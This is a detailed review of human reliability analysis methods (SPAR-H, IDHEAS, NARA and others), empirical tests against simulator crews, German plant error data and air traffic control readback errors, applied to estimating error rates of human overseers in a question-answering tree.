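| Poor environment | 1.15 | 8 | 2 |

The original HEART and NARA agree exactly on time and nearly agree on unfamiliarity. But a poor environment barely matters in HEART and is a major cause of error in NARA. The methods may differ partly in what they count as a poor environment, and nuclear plants may have worse ones. This is hard to tell because CORE-DATA was not public and no outsider had assessed its quality.

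### SPAR-H's two base rates and eight factors

SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method, has only two task types, which avoids the problem of choosing among nine. The NRC has used it since 1995 for quick assessments of plant events. For years its manuals gave no clear account of where the multipliers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) provides one.

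The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The diagnosis value is THERP's estimate for a control room crew that has 30 minutes to work out what has gone wrong. The action value matches several entries in the THERP tables and the Reactor Safety Study's figure for operating a switch by mistake.

In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) use "diagnosis" to mean all thinking, from interpreting a confusing accident to simply deciding to act. They tell analysts to include diagnosis in nearly every case, because operators rarely do anything important without some thought.

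The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. Unlike HEART, SPAR-H also has multipliers below 1, for conditions that make errors less likely.

| Factor | Harmful levels | Helpful levels |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10; inadequate, certain failure | Extra ×0.1; expansive ×0.01 |
| Stress | High ×2; extreme ×5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate ×2; high ×5 | Obvious diagnosis ×0.1 |
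| Experience and training | Low ×10 for diagnosis, ×3 for action | High ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor ×5; incomplete ×20; missing ×50 | Based on symptoms ×0.5, diagnosis only |
| Equipment and displays | Poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 | Good ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded ×5; unfit, certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 for diagnosis, ×5 for action | Good ×0.8 for diagnosis, ×0.5 for action |

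Many of these figures also come from THERP, sometimes indirectly. THERP has no general entry for a complex task, so the developers used its estimates for operators who face several alarms at once, treating four alarms as "moderately complex" and six as "highly complex". For fitness and work processes, they drew mainly on HEART. Most of the multipliers that lower the error probability come from expert judgement and have no direct link to data.

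SPAR-H is therefore not an independent check on THERP. If both methods give similar HEPs for a task, the reason may only be that they share a table. CREAM (the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method) is not an independent check either. Chandler and colleagues trace its values to four earlier methods and expert judgement.

For example, a crew might have to work out which of several valves is leaking and then close it. The analyst rates the diagnosis as moderately complex and the stress as high, so the HEP for diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. Closing the valve is simple but still stressful, so the HEP for action is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The crew fails if it gets either part wrong, so the total HEP is just under 0.042.

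Nearly all of the 0.042 comes from diagnosis. An analyst who classed the whole event as an action would get 0.002, 21 times lower. If the analyst keeps the diagnosis but decides that the crew has extra time for it, the diagnosis HEP falls from 0.04 to 0.004, and the total falls from 0.042 to about 0.006. One condition for "extra" is that the crew has more than 30 minutes, so a few minutes' difference in an estimate could change the answer sevenfold. Whaley and colleagues therefore warn against relying on overly precise estimates of time.

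They also warn against counting one problem under several factors. If a crew's main difficulty is that it has only five minutes, the analyst should count time but not complexity. If several systems have failed and the instruments give conflicting readings, the analyst should count complexity. The advice is sensible, but two analysts could easily disagree about which difficulty is the main one.

### Keeping the result between 0 and 1

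Multiplying by several large factors can give an impossible probability. Take a diagnosis by inexperienced operators (×10) with poor displays (×10) and high stress (×2). The combined multiplier is 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2. SPAR-H then uses a correction, in which *N* is the nominal HEP and *C* the combined multiplier:

HEP = (*N* × *C*) / (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1)

This gives 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by *C*, rather than the probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 200 makes them 200 to 99, which is a probability of 200/299, or about 0.67. However large *C* becomes, the HEP never reaches 1. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so the correction makes little difference to them. It would reduce the 0.04 in the valve example only to 0.039.

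The correction ensures that the result is a valid probability, but not that it is accurate. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply as the method assumes and may not be independent, and they leave both questions to further research.

Multiplying can also make an HEP too low. An experienced crew (×0.5) with expansive time (×0.01) and an obvious diagnosis (×0.1) would have an HEP of 0.000005. Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single HEP should be lower than 0.00001. They point out that a man in his forties has about a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying from a heart attack, so for a task that takes an hour, an HEP of one in a million leaves no room for any other cause of failure. An analyst can safely ignore heart attacks and many other unlikely events when the HEP is 0.001, but at one in a million these events, which the calculation leaves out, may be most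 of the risk.

SPAR-H also uses THERP's five levels of dependence, but applies them between whole tasks. Whaley and colleagues consider two task failures dependent when the same misunderstanding of the situation causes both. Misleading feedback can cause such a misunderstanding, as can a fault that looks like a familiar one. They regard dependence between whole tasks as the exception, so the analyst has to justify assuming it, whereas in THERP the analyst has to justify assuming independence.

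### IDHEAS, the regulator's newer family

By 2006 the NRC's commissioners were concerned about the number of methods in use, and asked the staff to propose a single method or explain when to use each. The staff developed a new one, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which is now a family of related methods. One of its main aims is to make different analysts' results more alike.

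Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, describe a version of the method for control room crews responding to a fault while the reactor is running. The analyst maps out what the crew should do, identifies the critical tasks and selects the ways the crew might fail at each one, such as missing a key alarm, dismissing important data or misinterpreting a procedure. Each failure mode has a decision tree of questions about the conditions, and the answers lead to an HEP. The analyst then combines the HEPs and allows for the crew's chances of correcting the error.

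This removes the most arbitrary step in HEART, which is deciding whether a condition is at 0.2 or 0.4 of its worst case. But the HEPs at the ends of the branches came from a panel of experts, so much of the judgement has moved from the analyst to the panel. That should improve consistency, since every analyst uses the same judgements, but it does not make those judgements more accurate.

IDHEAS-ECA is the version in general use. The NRC developed it in 2019 for assessing events and plant conditions and later extended it to all applications. The NRC's 2022 guide divides a human action into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The analyst selects failure modes and influencing factors for these functions, and a software tool calculates the HEP.

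The data behind IDHEAS is also more open than HEART's was in 1988. In a draft, the NRC sorted human error data into 27 tables, 20 of which cover the effects of individual factors. Only one table covers the combined effect of several factors, although every method in this family depends on knowing it. The NRC issued the collection as a research report in 2025. Most of the data comes from simulators and other sources specific to conventional reactors, so it may fit other kinds of work less well.

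Work on this family of methods continues. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, calls the project a continuing development, and PolicyRisk (2025) carried a notice inviting comments until January 2026 on a new report about dependence between human actions. In August 2026 the NRC's website described IDHEAS-ECA as useful for supporting the agency's decisions about risk.

### INTENT and mistaken decisions

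Most of these methods start with something the operator is supposed to do and estimate how likely the operator is to fail at it. They are less suited to cases where the operator decides, for what seem like good reasons, to do something else. INTENT, a method from 1990, was an early attempt to cover such cases.

Its developers observed that risk assessments usually left out such decisions because analysts found them hard to foresee and had no data to estimate their probability. They believed that most assessments therefore seriously understated the human contribution to system failures. They drew up a generic list of 20 potential errors of this kind from a database of reactor reliability and the incident reports that plants file with the NRC.

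A list helps an analyst who would otherwise not have considered these errors. But it includes only errors somebody has already thought of, and people can talk themselves into a bad decision in many ways. In ATHEANA, the analyst instead searches for circumstances that would make a wrong action seem right.

### Does the classification decide the answer?

The main objection to all of these methods is that the analyst largely determines the HEP by choosing how to classify the task. The log-keeping example showed this within HEART. The problem is more serious across methods, because the published values themselves differ, not just two people's readings of the same table.

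The methods give different nominal HEPs for an operator who has to work out what is wrong from a confusing set of alarms. SPAR-H gives 0.01. HEART gives 0.16 if the analyst treats this as a complex task. NARA gives 0.2 for interpreting a complex pattern of alarms, but 0.01 for judging which procedure to follow when training has covered the situation. CREAM gives 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis and 0.01 for a decision error, though the two are hard to tell apart. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 20 before the analyst considers stress, time or training.

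Defenders reply that the methods are mainly for ranking risks and finding remedies, and that neither use requires an exact HEP. Boring and Blackman write that SPAR-H "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates". They still consider it useful for classifying human contributions to risk, provided that analysts compare the results with the plant's history and with experts' understanding of the work. Similarly, Bell and Williams have little doubt that HEART's error-producing conditions matter, or about which ones matter more. They think the uncertainty is in the size of the effects.

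The reply is strongest when the method is used to compare remedies. In the pump example, restoring the old order of steps would reduce the HEP from 0.062 to 0.018, allowing enough time would reduce it to 0.021, and giving the job to an experienced technician would reduce it to 0.035. Improving morale would make hardly any difference. This ranking would be the same if the nominal HEP were 0.02 or 0.0004, because the nominal value cancels out of the comparison, so an analyst who has chosen the wrong task type can still give the plant good advice about which remedy to choose.

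The reply is weaker for ranking one task against another, since an analyst may classify one of them correctly and the other wrongly. The methods also sometimes disagree about which conditions matter more, as NARA's multiplier for a poor environment shows. The reply is almost no help to somebody who needs the error rate itself. About 333 of the 111,111 consultations in the question-answering tree described earlier would fail if each counted as a type F task, but 10,000 would fail if each counted as type D.

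## Tests of the methods against observed crews and known error rates

When published values for the same diagnosis differ by a factor of 20, most of them must be wrong, and comparing the methods with one another cannot show which. Researchers have therefore compared estimates with observed errors. Barry Kirwan gave analysts a set of tasks with known error rates. Research teams in Norway and the United States later asked analysts to predict how licensed operating crews would perform in a simulator.

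### Estimates checked against recorded error rates

In the 1990s Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a method used widely in the British nuclear industry. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the exercise. Thirty analysts took part, ten for each method, and Kirwan screened them for experience with their method. They had two days to estimate the HEPs of 30 tasks from descriptions. The true rates came from CORE-DATA, which NARA also uses. The rates for 29 of the tasks were based on errors observed in plants or simulators, and the rate for the other task was based on expert judgement.

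On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors* gives a range of 60% to 87%, which would be 18 to 26 estimates for 30 tasks. JHEDI's estimates were the most likely to overstate the chance of error, followed by HEART's and then THERP's.

A factor of ten in each direction is a generous test. Somebody who answered 0.003 to every question would pass on any task with a true rate between 0.0003 and 0.03, yet more than a quarter of the analysts' estimates failed. The correlations are better evidence that the methods work. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the recorded rates, so most of them could tell error-prone tasks from reliable ones. They were much worse at judging their own accuracy, which they got right only 23% of the time and overestimated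 about as often as they underestimated.

Kirwan's tasks were mostly practised actions and rule-following of the kind found in maintenance work. None required diagnosing an unfamiliar problem, so the 72% is weak evidence about the part of an overseer's work that resembles diagnosis. Even on these simpler tasks, the analysts using HEART often disagreed about the generic task type, the choice that most affects a HEART estimate.

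Two smaller tests had similar results. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing job under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and amount of information. The overall error rate was 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM, a method that converts judges' ratings of the working conditions into a probability, gave 0.037. All three estimates are within a factor of two of the observed rate. But when judges ranked the 12 combinations by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly with the real one (0.38). They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more. The judges were not HRA experts. Also, the "error" was servicing a machine too late, which participants had some incentive to risk because waiting let them finish more parts.

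Maguire applied HEART to flying tasks such as landing and hovering, and found the estimates were within a factor of ten of rates based on US Army records. Since aircrews rarely report mistakes that cause no incident, Maguire had to adjust the recorded rates upwards, so the test partly compared one estimate with another.

### Fourteen crews in the Halden simulator

The International HRA Empirical Study tested the methods on the kind of diagnosis that Kirwan had left out. In 2006, fourteen licensed crews from one nuclear plant went to the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. They faced two kinds of accident. In one, a tube bursts in a steam generator and lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system. In the other, the steam generators lose the feedwater they need to carry heat away from the reactor. Each accident had a basic version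 and a complex version that added failed instruments or other problems.

Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, count thirteen teams of analysts and thirteen failure events, each a crew's failure to take a specific action, usually within a time limit. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the NRC's final report, counts fifteen events because it adds two combinations of an early action and its later backup. The analysts received the procedures, descriptions of the accidents and details of how the crews worked. The staff who judged the crews' performance did not see the analysts' predictions.

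The table shows how many crews failed at each task. Simulator problems reduced the number of usable feedwater runs from fourteen to ten.

| Task | Basic version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Reduce the coolant pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Carry out a well-practised step with no time limit | 0 of 14 | Not tested |
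| Notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking | Not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Isolate a relief valve that does not close, within five minutes | Not tested | 0 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it late, but before the core is damaged | No crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

In most of these failures, the crew acted too late. Every crew eventually found the damaged steam generator, and no crew lost control of the reactor. The NRC counts the one crew that isolated the generator too late in the basic version as a failure in its detailed results but as a success in its summary. The crews also had three members, fewer than they would have had in an emergency at their own plant, and worked with screens after years of using conventional panels. Their failure rates under these conditions should therefore not be taken as rates for their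 own plant.

The same crews, with the same task and the same definition of failure, went from 1 failure in 14 to 7 in 14 when the radiation readings failed and a steam line broke. In the feedwater accident, seven crews waited too long to start emergency cooling. The procedure required them to start it once the water in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%, but two of the three gauges were faulty and would never show less than that.

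Only one of the three successful crews worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had driven up the reactor pressure through their own earlier actions, and under the procedure, high pressure is a separate reason to start the cooling. The NRC calls these two successes spurious but still counts them. If it had counted them as failures, the failure rate would have been 9 in 10.

### How far the predictions missed

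The teams' HEPs differed widely, though every team had the same information and definitions. After the NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each event, the rest still differed by up to about a hundredfold in the tube accident and by slightly more than tenfold in the feedwater accident. As a group, the teams gave higher HEPs to the hardest tube events than to the easy ones, but individual teams often ranked events wrongly or gave very similar HEPs to events of very different difficulty.

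The most serious errors in prediction were on the events that most crews failed. For the leaking valve and the complex version of finding the damaged steam generator, many teams' HEPs were too low to be consistent with the results. A Mexican team using ASEP, the short form of THERP, gave the leaking valve an HEP of 0.025. If that were right, and the crews failed independently, the chance of all seven failing would be about 6 in a trillion. The team had assumed that a crew in the correct procedure had no more diagnosing to do. But the next steps of the procedure led the crews away from the valve, and clear signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes were over. Many teams also underestimated the event with the faulty gauges, though most of their HEPs for it were already high, above 0.1.

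ASEP's deliberately cautious values did not prevent these underestimates. Yet the same team gave an HEP of 0.312 for starting the emergency cooling too late, an error that none of the seven crews made. The NRC found no method whose estimates were consistently too high or too low, and concluded that ASEP and SPAR-H may not be suitable for cautious screening. An analyst who screens with an HEP that is too low may drop an event that needs detailed study.

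Analysts who used ATHEANA, or the French method MERMOS, described how a crew might be misled, and their descriptions often matched what happened. Their HEPs were still no more accurate than other teams', because converting such a description into a probability depends on expert judgement. The ATHEANA team's HEPs were mostly poor for the tube accident and very close for the feedwater accident. Between the two analyses, the team had seen how the Halden crews behaved and adjusted its estimates accordingly, so familiarity with these crews may have helped more than the method did.

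The feedwater accident also provided a rare test of THERP's rules for dependence. The seven crews that missed the first deadline had another 25 minutes to start the cooling, and all seven succeeded. By then, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made it much easier to see that they were broken. Most teams had assumed that a crew that had failed once was likely to fail again, and had used the THERP formulas to raise the HEP. The formulas account for what the two attempts have in common, such as the same people and the same procedure, but not for new information that arrives between them. Seven successes are too few to show that the formulas are generally too pessimistic, but they suggest that a second attempt is more likely to succeed when the person has learned something since the first. In a question-answering tree, a copy of the overseer who receives the same question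 in the same words would not have this advantage.

### The American follow-up

The NRC supported a second study at an American plant, partly to find out how much of the disagreement was due to the analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on four crews of five licensed operators in the plant's training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions. Two teams used each of ATHEANA, SPAR-H, ASEP and the Electric Power Research Institute's method, and the ninth used a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew at work and interview the trainers.

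The crews' results covered four events:

| Event | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Hardest: loss of cooling water, including the supply to the reactor coolant pumps' seals | 4 of 4 |
| A difficult action after a loss of feedwater followed by a burst tube | 3 of 4 |
| An easier action in the same accident | 0 of 4 |
| Easiest: a burst tube with no complications | 0 of 3 |

Most teams ranked these events correctly, apart from some confusion over the order of the two hardest. Many underestimated the hardest event, as at Halden. Some had not studied closely enough how the accident would unfold, and others had drawn wrong conclusions from their interviews. Liao and colleagues warn that relying too much on the opinions of trainers or operators can make an estimate worse. The trainers' opinions also seemed to differ more as the accidents became more complex.

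The event that all nine teams judged easiest is more relevant to a careful overseer. Their HEPs for it varied widely, and a couple were much lower than the rest. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that HRA specialists do not agree on a baseline HEP for generally good conditions. An analyst would need such a baseline for a rested, well-trained overseer working without time pressure. The success of three crews could not show which team's HEP was right.

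*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports significant agreement between the Norwegian and American findings on the methods' strengths and weaknesses. This is reassuring, since the crews, plants and simulators were different. But the findings are not fully independent, because some analysts took part in both studies and most of the American participants knew the earlier results.

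### Separating the method from the analyst

At Halden, only SPAR-H had two teams that used exactly the same method, so differences between predictions could come from the methods or the people using them. An exercise in the 1980s had already suggested that the people matter a great deal. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, had asked fifteen teams to analyse the same maintenance procedures and the same loss of power at a German reactor.

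For the maintenance work, the organisers removed one source of disagreement at a time. At first each team used its own approach, and the teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare the results. The organisers then told the teams which errors to analyse and asked them to use mainly THERP and SLIM, but the HEPs still varied widely. Finally, the organisers supplied a single error, the failure to notice that part of a valve had not closed, and asked the teams only to estimate its probability. The spread narrowed, but considerable differences remained. Some THERP users had used different tables, and many who used the same table had chosen different entries. Boring and colleagues note that THERP was nevertheless the most consistent method in the exercise. Nobody had observed real operators doing the work, so the exercise could not show which team's estimates were most accurate.

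The American study allowed a fairer comparison. For most events, teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H's results were less consistent than those of the other methods. Liao and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to decisions that the methods leave to the analyst:

- Teams split the same job into different steps, and some overlooked the thinking involved in following a procedure.
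- They disagreed about how long the crew would need. In methods that calculate the HEP from the available time, a small difference here can change the result greatly.
- Some gave credit for the chance that the crew would correct an error, while others left it out to be cautious.
- They rated the same working condition differently, or counted it under a different factor.

Plain misunderstanding played a part too, since one unusual HEP came from a team that had misread the definition of the event.

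The two studies do not establish that the analyst accounts for a factor of ten in the hundredfold spread at Halden and the choice of method for the rest. The American teams had visited the plant and may have learned from the Halden results, so their agreement may be better than usual. The studies do show that analysts can use the same method and reach different answers. A report that "SPAR-H gives 0.004" for an overseer's task depends on a series of personal judgements, and another competent analyst might well have arrived at 0.04.

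### What a run without failures can show

The studies are much better at exposing HEPs that are too low than at confirming low ones. In the American study and the feedwater part of the Halden study, the researchers turned the crews' results into probabilities with a Bayesian calculation. This starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what to believe before seeing any data, and updates it with the results. They used the Jeffreys prior, a common choice when little is known in advance. With *x* failures in *n* runs, the mean estimate of the HEP is

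(*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The estimate is 4.5/5, or 0.9, when all four crews failed, and 0.5/5, or 0.1, when none did. The 0.1 should not be read as the crews' true failure rate, because with so little data it depends strongly on the prior. For the same result, a flat prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would give 1/6. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95th percentile of about 0.36.

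A small sample of crews can refute a low HEP estimate but cannot confirm one. If the true HEP were 0.001, four crews would all succeed 99.6% of the time. If it were 0.1, they would still all succeed 66% of the time, so four successes favour the lower value by a factor of only about 1.5. Four failures are far more informative, because they would occur in one in 10,000 such samples at an HEP of 0.1 and one in a trillion at 0.001.

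Adding a few more crews does not help much. At Halden, ten successes in ten runs gave a mean HEP of 0.046 and a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.17. Almost any reasonable prediction falls in that range, so the teams' good results on the easy events are weak evidence for their methods. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned and Future Direction*, similarly notes that fourteen successes in fourteen runs cannot distinguish an HEP of 0.01 from one of 0.00001.

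The researchers would need 499 runs without a failure to bring the mean estimate down to 0.001, and about 1,900 to be 95% sure that the HEP was below 0.001. A given accident can surprise a crew only once, so 1,900 runs would require 1,900 crews. At Halden's pace of two crews a week, the experiment would last some 18 years, or longer if any crew failed.

The researchers knew this and relied more on what they saw the crews do. They ranked the events by difficulty, counting near misses and visible confusion as well as failures, and checked whether the teams had predicted the same order and causes. This is a sensible use of fourteen crews, though it does not give an absolute failure rate.

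### Simulator records and the regulator's data collection

Pooling the results of many experiments is only a partial remedy. Bye reports that the Halden project observed more than 60 crews in over 250 simulator runs between 2002 and 2018. Even if every run had tested the same task and no crew had ever failed, the mean estimate of the error probability would be about 0.002. The runs actually covered more than 30 scenarios, many designed to be difficult.

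Routine training provides far more data, because operators practise in simulators throughout their careers. In the NRC's SACADA database, instructors record how crews perform during this training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has a similar programme, HuREX, which divides simulator records into small tasks with countable opportunities for error. Dividing the work this finely makes low error rates easier to measure, since one simulated accident may contain dozens of readings and switch operations. However, it assumes that readings by different crews in different accidents are all instances of the same task. The Halden results give some reason to doubt this, since crews were seven times as likely to fail at the same task when the instruments misled them.

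*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a 2021 draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes the data behind IDHEAS, which combine simulator records with plant experience, laboratory experiments, data from other industries and expert judgement. They acknowledge that many older HRA methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. One table gives error rates under the best conditions. Another lists situations in which a high percentage of people failed, so that analysts can recognise similar ones.

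The collection should make future estimates easier to check, because critics can look up the data behind them. The collection is not an independent test of IDHEAS-ECA, because the NRC used most of the data to build that method. Neither the Halden study nor the American one tested IDHEAS-ECA, which is newer than both.

Data are also needed on how operators perform as screens replace dials and switches. To compare the two, Halden researchers developed what Bye calls micro-tasks, in which an operator answers a short question about a frozen or nearly frozen picture of the plant. At an American training simulator, operators did these tasks on conventional panels and on tablet displays. In the preliminary results, the digital displays did not increase error rates and seemed to help with some comparisons and calculations. Error rates depended as much on the kind of thinking required as on the kind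 of display, and differed greatly between simple checks and calculations.

Micro-tasks are more like a consultation than simulated accidents are, because one person answers one question. They are also short enough to repeat many times, which makes it practical to measure much lower error rates. But they leave out the surrounding events, which were the main reason experienced crews failed at Halden.

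## Error rates counted in real work

Real work takes place in surroundings that micro-tasks leave out, and people repeat it far more often than any simulator exercise. But plants, airlines and hospitals mostly record what went wrong, and seldom how often people did the same job without problems.

### Why event reports lack a denominator

American nuclear plants must report certain unsafe or potentially unsafe conditions to the NRC. Voska and O'Brien (1984), in *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, describe a file of more than 30,000 such reports, then growing by about 5,000 a year. Their laboratory, Brookhaven, had reviewed more than 11,800 abstracts and found human errors involving pumps, valves or electrical components in about 9% of them.

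That 9% is the share of reported events in which somebody's mistake played a part, not an error rate. So it would fall if the plants' equipment broke down more often, even if the operators worked as before.

Counting the errors also takes interpretation. One report attributed a pump's test failure to a mechanical fault, although the pump would have worked if the operators had set its valves correctly. Researchers at Iowa State University avoided having to count opportunities for error by dividing all operator errors by elapsed time, which gave failures per hour. Voska and O'Brien found this rate of little use, because a risk assessment needs the probability of failure on a particular action. An operator who turns 50 valves an hour and one who turns two could have the same hourly rate and very different HEPs.

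### How the German studies found the opportunities

The most thorough attempt to fill the gap is a German study, *Verifikation von Zuverlässigkeitsdaten für Personalhandlungen und Datenverbreiterung im Rahmen der PSA* (Preischl, 2010). Preischl searched GRS's database of nearly 6,000 reportable events for errors that met two conditions.

The task had to be countable, such as a regular test or a reactor start-up. The error also had to make the event reportable immediately and in every case, for example by shutting down the reactor. If colleagues could quietly correct a mistake, some errors would never reach the database and the estimated rate would be too low. Preischl then interviewed plant staff to reconstruct the working conditions, and ended a count when the plant changed the task.

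One sample covers the cleaning of a turbine's oil filters, a familiar job that workers did from memory. Once, a worker forgot to close a drain valve afterwards, and when the filter next went into service, the oil ran out and the turbine shut down. Workers had done the job 1,470 times by then. The count stops there because the plant responded by adding a checklist and a second worker. With the Jeffreys prior, which the Halden researchers also used, one error in 1,470 attempts gives an HEP of 1.5/1,471, or about 0.001.

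The search produced 126 promising events. Preischl had time to finish 45 of them, and 37 of those gave usable samples, from 13 plants. The table compares some of the results with THERP. The THERP values are means, so the familiar 0.003 for skipping a written step appears as 0.0038.

| Error | Errors and opportunities | Estimated HEP | THERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the wrong control on a panel | 7 in 4,588 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 to 0.0038 |
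| Skipping a step in a long procedure with tick boxes | At least 2 in 651 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Skipping a written step under moderately high stress | 2 in 180 | 0.014 | 0.0075 |
| Releasing a button too soon | 1 in 1,488 | 0.001 | 0.0038 |
| Forgetting a step while moving fuel, under high stress and with poor controls | 1 in 7 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Forgetting a step in a very familiar job | 1 in 1,470 | 0.001 | None |
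| Misunderstanding an ambiguous written instruction | 1 in 40 | 0.04 | None |

The agreement is good for a handbook that drew so heavily on judgement and on work outside nuclear plants. It is also fairly easy to achieve, because a sample with a single error has very wide bounds. One of the seven wrong-control samples would fit any HEP from 0.0002 to 0.004. The pooled figure for wrong controls is much more precise, with a 90% range from 0.0008 to 0.0027.

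*Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants* (Preischl and Hellmich, 2016) reports 74 usable estimates after a second round of work. THERP has values for only 26 of them, and 18 of those values agree with the estimates. Several of the estimates concern failures of memory or thinking, which the THERP handbook has little on.

The ambiguous instruction is the case closest to an overseer's work. A shift worker read that the plant's water-level gauges had to be running before the level was lowered, and took this to mean one gauge when it meant both. THERP assumes in its values for omitted steps that the person never read the step, but an overseer is probably more likely to read a question and misunderstand it. The estimated error probability of 0.04 is based on only one error, and its 90% range is 0.004 to 0.09.

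### Tasks that never failed

All 37 samples contain at least one error, because samples were added to the database only when an error occurred. This biases the estimates upwards. Suppose 100 different tasks each have a true HEP of 0.0001, and workers do each task 1,000 times. About ten of the tasks will produce an error. An analyst who looks only at those ten will estimate an HEP of about 0.0015 for each, which is 15 times the true value.

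Preischl and Fassmann (2013), in *Quantifizierung der Zuverlässigkeit von Personalhandlungen durch Auswertung der aktuellen deutschen Betriebserfahrung*, therefore looked for tasks that had never gone wrong. At one plant they identified actions where a mistake would certainly have led to a report, so they could count the actions without a report as error-free. Staff had pressed the right button during the full-load test of an emergency diesel generator about 2,010 times without an error, which gives a human error probability of 0.00025, about a fifth of THERP's 0.0013.

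When no errors are observed, the formula depends only on the number of attempts, so mistakes with the same number of attempts get the same estimate. Preischl and Fassmann list seven mistakes that could have spoiled the diesel test, from misreading a gauge to pressing a button too late. All seven get the same HEP, 0.00025, though they are surely not equally likely.

The selection still has a visible effect. A second test at the same plant adds another 1,460 attempts in which nobody pressed a wrong button. Pooling both tests with the seven earlier wrong-control samples would lower the estimate from 0.0016 to 0.0009. Including all the other panel operations that have never caused an event might lower it further.

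Practice makes a much larger difference than this. Preischl and Fassmann put the chance of forgetting a step at 0.0001 for a highly practised action, 0.03 for one people seldom performed, and 0.37 for one they hardly ever performed. They list no stress or bad equipment in any of the three cases. The last figure can only come from a handful of attempts, but even the first two differ by a factor of 300.

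Two details in Preischl's data also matter for a question-answering tree. Workers who had misremembered what a task required could repeat the mistake in a series of similar actions, which Preischl treats as a sign of complete dependence. In two samples too small to give a reliable rate, operators misinterpreted an alarm four times out of four. Each time, work going on could have set off the alarm, so there was an innocent explanation. As at Halden, nearly everyone who faced a misleading situation made an error.

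None of the 37 samples comes from an accident, and Preischl concluded that estimates for diagnosis would still have to come from simulators and expert judgement.

### Misheard instructions in air traffic control

In aviation, radio recordings are a better source than event reports. Controllers give instructions, pilots repeat them, and the controller is supposed to notice if the repetition, or readback, is wrong. The recordings contain every routine exchange, so researchers can count the opportunities for error as well as the errors.

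The FAA, the American aviation regulator, examined 49 hours of recordings from ten control towers. Fewer than 1% of the 8,444 messages from controllers to pilots resulted in a communication error. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) report in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* that earlier studies found about one readback error per hour on each radio frequency. The two figures are consistent, since the towers averaged 172 messages an hour and one error in 172 is 0.6%.

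Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analysed 51 hours of radio communication from five American centres that control aircraft between airports, and found that about 71% of pilots' responses were faulty. The rate is this high mainly because they counted a response as faulty if it left anything out, as when a pilot answered only "roger" or repeated one instruction out of two. Omissions account for 67.4 of the 71 percentage points. Only 4.0% of responses contained a wrong or transposed item, such as a changed digit in an altitude.

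Even 4.0% is several times the tower figure. The studies covered different settings and used different denominators, pilots' responses in one and controllers' messages in the other. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the length of a message. An instruction to contact a named centre on a given frequency contains two pieces of information by the rules of an earlier study and seven by those of Prinzo and colleagues. The earlier study found that 78% of messages had one or two pieces, compared with fewer than 1% under the newer rules.

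Both wrong items and omissions became more common when a message covered more than one topic, such as a new altitude and a new heading. Prinzo and colleagues recommend covering at most three topics per message and sending a route change by itself. An overseer who receives a question with several conditions may have the same difficulty, although a written question, unlike a spoken one, stays on the screen.

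The evidence on how many of these errors controllers catch is poor. Later research on approach control found a readback error rate of 6%, with controllers failing to correct 92% of the errors. If that is typical, readback is a very weak check. But this research used different counting rules from the earlier studies, which may explain much of the high error rate and perhaps the high miss rate too.

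Pilots prevented some errors themselves. In the recordings that Prinzo and colleagues studied, pilots asked for a full or partial repeat 112 times, usually when the message named a place or a control centre. An overseer in HCH could similarly ask a subquestion about an unclear term, if they noticed it was unclear.

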